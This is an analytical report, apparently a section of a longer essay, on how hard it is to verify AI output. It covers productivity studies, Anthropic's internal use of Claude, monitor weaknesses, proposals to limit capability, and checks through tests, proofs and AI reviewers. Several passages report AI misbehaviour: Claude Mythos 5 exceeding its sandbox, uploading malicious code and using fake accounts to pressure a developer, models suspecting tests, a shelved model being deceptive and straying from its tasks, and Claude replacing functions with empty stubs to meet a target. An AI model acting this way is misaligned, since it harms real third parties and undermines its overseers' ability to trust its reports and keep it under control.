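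METR considered the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One participant said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves three hours out of 20, or 15 per cent. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR will find no saving.

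The pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people who could earn more elsewhere. Some participants used several agents at once and could no longer say how long each task took. METR still collected data on more than 800 tasks, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem when it says that METR could not repeat the study because programmers refused to take part. But the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. METR thinks AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how current tools affect programmers' speed.

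METR has since tried less expensive methods, which give much larger figures. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff did with a coding agent in January 2026, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. By this measure, the agent made the work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, depending on the person. However, the staff had chosen which tasks to give the agent, and the result depends on how accurate the model's estimates are.

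METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it increased the *value* of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference could arise if people use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have done. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without improving the project very much.

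METR doubted even the lower figures. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave a figure of ten times or more on at least two questions about value. METR could look at public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

If programmers misjudge their own speed, their employers may misjudge the tool's benefit too. The early benefits assumed in the argument's first premise may therefore be partly an illusion. Adopters' early impressions of the benefit may be too high or, for a team still learning to use the tool, too low. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises a DORA report from May 2026 which describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months before output climbs. FORTRAN's customers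 could check its speed with a clock, but to measure what a coding agent saves, a company has to run something like METR's trial, and its staff may refuse to work without the agent.

### Do employers push, or do programmers pull?

Some large companies have encouraged staff to use more AI. The Next Web reported that Amazon had a leaderboard based on tokens, the small pieces of text by which suppliers measure AI use, and later ended it. Uber used up its AI budget in four months. Ranking people by tokens rewards them for using AI whether or not the results are good, and gives them no credit for time spent reading what an agent wrote. But two companies don't show how common such targets are, and Uber's heavy spending could reflect its programmers' enthusiasm as easily as instructions from management.

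Much of the demand seems to come from programmers themselves. Sonar found that 35 per cent of the people using the most popular AI tools did so through personal accounts that their employers had not approved. Among ChatGPT users the share was 52 per cent. Employers cannot set rules for checking a tool if they do not know that their staff are using it.

The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because the figure relies on an AI model's estimates of people's salaries. Still, it fits the reluctance to join the second trial. Individuals can come to depend on a tool through habit, long before their company has rebuilt its systems around it.

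Programmers may also feel pressure from each other. Stack Overflow found that 79 per cent of those learning something new wanted to improve their AI skills, and said everyone is "being asked to get onboard or get left behind". A programmer who fears losing a promotion to a faster colleague is in much the same position as a firm that fears losing customers. Such competition can exist even in an organisation with no rivals, such as a city's water company.

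Organisations that hold back from AI tools do not seem to do so mainly because they cannot verify them. Pogorelec reported that, in JetBrains' survey, organisations that used no AI in their build and release systems said it was a low priority, they worried about privacy and intellectual property, their existing setup worked well, or it cost too much. Smaller companies were more likely to be satisfied with their existing setup. If competition were forcing every firm to adopt AI at once, fewer would call it a low priority, though using AI in these systems may matter less to customers than using it to write the product.

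The evidence on profits is also ambiguous. McKinsey, the consultancy, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. If all the firms in a market adopt the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Profits would also stay flat if managers had overestimated the savings, as METR's programmers did, or if the gains had not yet arrived.

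The difference in AI use between industries is also weak evidence about competition. Computing and publishing firms use AI far more than the average American business, but they do more of the writing and programming that the tools are good at. Like FORTRAN, coding agents could spread mainly because they save money, or they could spread because managers copy one another.

To show that competition makes firms check less, a researcher would need to know what the same firms would have done if their rivals had waited. A survey of programmers cannot show that, but records of their work might help. The websites where programmers submit pull requests log when each one opened, who approved it and what the reviewers wrote. If firms' reviews became shorter just after a rival launched a similar product, but reviews at public bodies using the same tools did not, that would be much better evidence than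 the surveys provide.

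## AI companies that rely on their own models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google trained their own models and employ many of the people who know most about testing them. Unlike a bank that uses a supplier's coding agent, they can see how the model was trained, so a supplier's secrecy cannot explain what they leave unverified. They also compete closely, so if pressure from rivals leads any adopters to skip checks, these companies should be among them.

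### How much of the work the models do

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence of how AI companies rely on their own models comes almost entirely from patchy information the companies choose to release. The figures below come from Anthropic and may not be typical of its rivals.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the newest model as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the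 true gain was somewhat smaller, and cited METR's finding that programmers can overestimate how much AI increases their output.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

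By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. Such a large rise in six months is unlikely to be due to sampling error, but the 26 per cent is too high if Claude tends to overrate its own part in a project.

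### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

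METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The calculation used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI capability.

| Calculation | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
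| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other developers do.

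METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration in Anthropic's improvement of its models. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. However, the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press.

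Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but the public cannot check most of them and has to rely on METR's judgement.

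METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Unlike the firms Microsoft paid to assess its cloud service, METR has no fee to lose, but it does need Anthropic's permission to carry out another review.

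In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

The next risk report, in August, had a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

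METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

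### Why the companies cannot fully verify their models

Anthropic can read every number inside Claude, but nobody can yet use them to predict everything the model will do. There is also no exact specification of good behaviour to check it against. Developers therefore learn how a model behaves mostly by testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

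A model that behaves properly in 10,000 test scenarios could still misbehave in about 3 cases out of 10,000, by the 3/*n* rule. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家. If each decision carried that risk, the agents could misbehave 300,000 times a month without contradicting such test results.

The rule also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. If only the other 4 per cent counted as evidence of how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test, 10,000 good results would shrink to 400, and the highest failure rate compatible with them would rise from 0.03 to 0.75 per cent. This is the most pessimistic reading,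 because a model that suspects a test may still act as it otherwise would, and it may suspect tests just as often in real work.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But Help Net Security reported in November 2026, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, that the model more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

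Improvement is also hard to interpret when models may know they are being tested. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. They disagreed about whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More tests of the same kind would not settle this, because a model that had only learned to recognise tests would pass those too.

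Models are also starting to exceed what existing tests can measure. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without writing new tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

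Companies therefore also monitor their agents. One of Anthropic's automated monitors checks actions before agents take them, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Another monitor examines finished work, flags about 100,000 records a week, and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. It makes sense to show people only the most suspicious cases, since they are bad at spotting rare faults. But they will never see a dangerous action that the monitor ranks too low.

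METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found some in the version in use up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified the repairs. Monitors often read an agent's written reasoning about what to do next, as well as its actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties such oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

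### A simulation connected to the internet

The test itself can also be faulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

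Checking that a test computer is offline is easy compared with verifying a model. Trying to open a public web page from inside the simulation would probably have exposed the mistake.

Finding the incidents afterwards took much more work. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. The agent found three incidents, but its search left out some transcripts. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Claude was again judging the work of Claude models, but the result showed that the first search had not missed many obvious cases.

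Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These cases had real victims, and the models had seen but discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Their belief that nothing was real may have made them behave worse, whereas the usual worry about test awareness is that a model will behave better in a test than in real life.

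In a separate AISI test, staff deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

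### Do rivals set the pace?

Anthropic argues that, without global coordination, companies have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thinks a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. This resembles the stag hunt, in which a firm holds back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. However, a company that intended to continue whatever its rivals did could make the same statement without giving anything up.

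Anthropic's actions are better evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic also withheld METR's best evidence because other developers could use it, so in this case competition directly reduced what outsiders could verify. But a company might also have withheld the same material simply because it feared speeding up a dangerous technology.

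OpenAI's behaviour fits the race account less well. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

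OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that competition does not always make a company release one, since a company that cared only about being first would have released it. The decision does not show what OpenAI would do about a fault that mainly harmed other people. A deceptive model could cost its maker a great deal in lost customers and lawsuits, and in the two-firm game, a firm that expects a fault to cost it enough holds back regardless of what its rival does.

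A company's own researchers can still use a model that it withholds from customers. Customers and rivals notice a late release, but they can see little of the model's internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up apart from one jump. Data on the company's unreleased models ruled that out.

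### A limit that rivals could check

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

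Such a limit needs a number that everyone can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, while one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

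Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also objected that loss measures a model only after the first stage of training. It misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these examples from OpenAI's models:

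| Model | Loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss could fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable on this index. Kaplan also objected that a company can shift a model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test text, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan preferred a combination of measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

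Each measure would require rivals to verify something different.

| Measure | What a rival would have to verify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | That each company tested its best model on the same text in the same way | Companies use their own code, so only their trends are comparable |
| Ability to evade monitoring | That the model showed its full ability | A model that suspects a test may hold back |
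| How much AI speeds up research | Internal records of experiments and AI use | Companies want to keep these from rivals |
| Computing power | How much each company uses, and for what | Companies can conceal training, and the same chips have many uses |

Anthropic has called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Yet Anthropic dropped the exercise in which METR had planned to check how computing power was divided between capability and safety. Even if a limit could be measured perfectly, it would be harder to establish whether a company that wants to exceed it has adequate safeguards. Its rivals would have to judge that from tests with all the weaknesses described above.

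### Could companies legally agree to slow down?

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers would pay more or get less. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers alleged the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

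The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that the antitrust experts who answered its question mostly opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The subscribers have a reasonable argument if a slowdown only denies them better chatbots, but a weaker one if it also reduces harm to other people.

Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that each company could adopt individually, which may be easier to defend than a contract between rivals. But the lawsuit treats public statements alone as an agreement, so even this approach may carry some legal risk. Verifying a slowdown makes the problem worse, because the records that would prove it, such as training plans and release dates, are the kind of information that competition law discourages rivals from sharing.

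An outside body could collect each company's records and tell the others only whether it had stayed within the limit. Six AI companies have already agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors, who might do this. Each company would then receive a conclusion about the others without most of the evidence, much as the public did about Anthropic from METR, and would have to decide whether that was enough to justify holding back.

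## Making checks cheaper: tests, proofs and AI reviewers

Most of the checks described so far take people's time. Programmers read pull requests, auditors question staff, and METR kept the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Computing keeps getting cheaper but experts' time does not, so AI may produce more and more work that nobody can afford to have checked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) modelled this possibility in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Whether they are right depends on how much of the checking can be done by machines.

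### The pessimistic case

In the model, an AI agent takes over a task when it can do it for less than a person's wage. Extra computing power keeps lowering the agent's cost, so agents eventually take over nearly everything. The cost of verifying the result is

*w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is how long a mistake takes to show, and *S* is the expert's experience. The delay matters because Catalini and colleagues assume that an expert who approves work stays answerable for it until any mistake would have shown. An adopter pays for the check only if the check costs less than the most the adopter is willing to spend on verifying that task.

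Comparing the two costs gives four zones:

| Zone | Can AI do it for less than a person? | Can the adopter afford to verify it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A short piece of code |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A ten-year business strategy |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Tuning a piano |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Bringing on a junior colleague |

Suppose the wage is 100, experience is 5, and the adopter will spend up to 150 on verification. Verification costs 20 if a mistake takes 1 unit of time to show and 100 if it takes 5, so the adopter pays for it in both cases. If the mistake takes 50 units to show, verification costs 1,000 and the adopter skips it. Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to decline, because people gain it by doing the routine work that agents take over. If experience falls from 5 to 3, verification costs 167 when a mistake takes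 5 units to show, so the adopter stops checking for those mistakes too.

In the runaway risk zone, an adopter can still profit from unchecked work when other people bear much of the harm. Catalini and colleagues add that firms check too little even when they could afford to check more, because each firm's checks produce tools and knowledge that others use for free.

This argument depends on verification continuing to require human time, which is partly a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as verification only while it needs human judgement. Once a machine can do it, for example by running an automated test, they count it as ordinary execution. Verification in their sense therefore can't be automated, but a task may come to need less of it. They accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check even if nobody understands how the AI found them.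 They are more pessimistic about AI reviewers, which they expect to share the blind spots of the AI under review. They assume this in their model without measurements to support it.

### Testing a new program against an old one

An automated test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one, so someone must first decide what the correct output is. When a company translates a program into another programming language, as in the earlier payroll example, it can get most of the correct outputs by running the old program.

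Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes, so in May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate Bun's 535,000 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and employs its team.

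1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down in a guide.
2. Copies of Claude, as many as 64 at a time, translated the 1,448 files. Two further copies reviewed each translation, and another applied their corrections.
3. The copies worked through about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
4. They ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the new program until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

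Bun's programmers had written their tests in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig original and the translation. Willison (2026) observed that they could act as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program must pass. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner and the AI reviewers could also check the translation against the Zig code.

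Claude sometimes met a target without doing the work. When asked to get the code to compile, for example, it replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were really running before accepting the finished program.

The tests still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known ones that the translation introduced, all since repaired. One instruction was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the feature worked in the programmers' own copies but failed in the copies users received. A placeholder number cut the limit on long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Certain text files with an odd number of bytes crashed the program.

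A million passed comparisons are weaker evidence than the 3/*n* rule suggests, because programmers write tests for the situations they have thought of. After the translation, Bun's team began feeding random inputs to the parts of the program that read files. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes.

机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026) reports that Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asked why such thorough tests had not caught the bugs in the old version. Because the tests had missed those bugs, they could not establish that the new program was free of faults. But Sumner needed only to show that it was no worse than the old one. The Rust compiler also catches many of the memory faults that the tests had missed. Most of the 19 new faults were of another kind, caused by code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

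People remained a bottleneck. In a sceptical account, *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted the open pull requests from Bun's bot. They rose by about 67 a day, from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, and Bun had gone 11 weeks without a new release. Many of the changes may have been trivial, but somebody still had to decide whether to accept each one. Willison later reported the release of Bun 1.4, the first stable version since the translation.

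GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replaced its program more gradually when it moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agents from TypeScript to Rust in 2026. Stephen Toub of Microsoft, who led the work, wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite this size was not affordable before agents.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days until the tests passed | About 14.5 weeks |
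| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Leader's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |
| Standard of correctness | The old tests and the old code | The old program, automated tests and human review |

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. Users were running a mixture of old and new components, and a new fault probably came from the latest replacement. This makes faults easier to trace, but it leaves users to discover some of them.

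InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests for more than 800,000 lines of code, an average of over 6,000 lines each. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read all the code. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) reports that no human read all of it.

According to Engineer's Codex, the old application acts as a specification, but agents miss its hidden behaviour. Suppose a shop's old billing program has always rounded half a penny down. Nobody wrote a test for this because nobody remembers deciding it, yet the shop's accounts depend on it. An agent rewriting the program could round half a penny up and still pass every test.

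### Proofs that a machine can check

Even a calculator has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, but a proof can cover every one.

In a machine-checked proof, a small trusted program confirms every step. A person or an AI first writes the claim and the proof in an exact language, such as that of the proof checker Lean. The claim might be that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. By the definition of even, the numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers.
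2. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*.
3. By the rule for brackets, that equals 2(*m* + *n*).
4. Since *m* + *n* is a whole number, the sum is even by definition.

The checker uses a short list of permitted rules to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. If an AI had written 2(*m* + *n* + 1) in the third step, the checker would have rejected the proof.

The adopter doesn't have to trust the person or AI model that found the proof. The model may be huge, secret and often wrong, but its wrong proofs fail the check. The adopter has to trust only the core of the checker, typically a few thousand lines of code, plus the computer it runs on and the basic axioms. The adopter can also run the proof through a second checker written by different programmers, much as Wheeler's method checks one compiler with another.

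Until recently, such proofs took too much work to write for most software. The classic case is seL4, the core of an operating system. Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code did what their specification required (*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, 2009). Designing and writing the program took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, though roughly nine of those went on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team found 144 faults in the code while working on the proof, which ran to about 200,000 lines. At 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving a program the size of GitHub's would take about 1,800 person-years.

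AI has changed this first in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written, computer-checked proof that the pure form of quantum Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Dan Kagan-Kans covered the result in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). Five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and their fellow committee members also objected that earlier human work had not received proper credit, which proof checkers do not assess.

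In November an AI system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing question about how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. The system took less than three days, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had understood it.

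Language models are also starting to write proofs about software. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models thousands of exact specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that each met its specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny's higher score relies on a large automatic solver, which the adopter also has to trust. Most of the problems were small, but today's models are much stronger than those of 2025.

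In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Claude had rewritten the widely used compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

A program that compressed nothing and left every file unchanged would also return the original, so it would satisfy that last claim too. The proof is correct, but an adopter also needs the tests, or further proofs, to know that the library compresses files.

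The same thing happens with simpler programs. Suppose a company wants a function that sorts a list of numbers.

| Specification | A useless program that satisfies it | Its result for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Always return an empty list | Nothing |
| The output is also as long as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| The output also contains every number in the input, as many times as the input does | None: the output must be the sorted list | 1, 2, 3 |

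A program that meets the third specification may still take a year to finish or send a copy of the list to a stranger. Similarly, someone could have proved that an encryption library followed the Dual EC standard exactly, and the back door would still have been there.

Proofs move the need for human judgement from the program to the specification. How much time this saves depends on how much shorter the specification is than the program. A famous conjecture may take a few lines to state, but the main specification of seL4 ran to about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the program. Still, people have to read the specification thoroughly only once. Whenever the program changes, an AI can write a new proof and the checker can confirm it the same day.

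### When one AI reviews another

When work has no complete set of tests or exact specification, the remaining way to save human time is to have one AI system review another's output. Sumner's reviewers, also copies of Claude, each saw only the changes to the code, not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One found that a piece of code would hand back the same memory twice, a fault the compiler had not caught.

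Since AI reviews are cheap, an adopter can buy several, but extra reviews help less when the reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults and each of two reviewers misses 10 per cent of them. If their misses are independent, about 10 faults will get past both reviewers. If they miss the same faults, 100 will.

| | Missed by the first | Missed by both | Share that gets through |
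|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| The second misses 60 per cent of what the first missed | 100 | 60 | 6% |

Adding more reviewers may not help much. If the overlap arises because no copy of the model can detect certain faults, those faults make up about 5.8 per cent of the total in this example, and even a hundred copies would miss them.

A second reviewer can be worth having even if it misses some of the same faults as the first. By the checking rule, if 1 per cent of outputs contain a fault and each fault costs the adopter 5,000, a second review prevents an average loss of 4.5 per output if it is independent and 2 if it overlaps with the first. An AI review that costs 50 cents pays for itself either way. But an adopter that wrongly believes its reviewers are independent may expect 1 per cent of faults to get through when 6 per cent do, and so drop its human checks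 too early.

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem from one specification, then ran every version on a million random test cases.

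Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed in about 1 per cent of cases. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, compared with roughly 130 if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson concluded that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to make the same errors.

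Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

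Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it.

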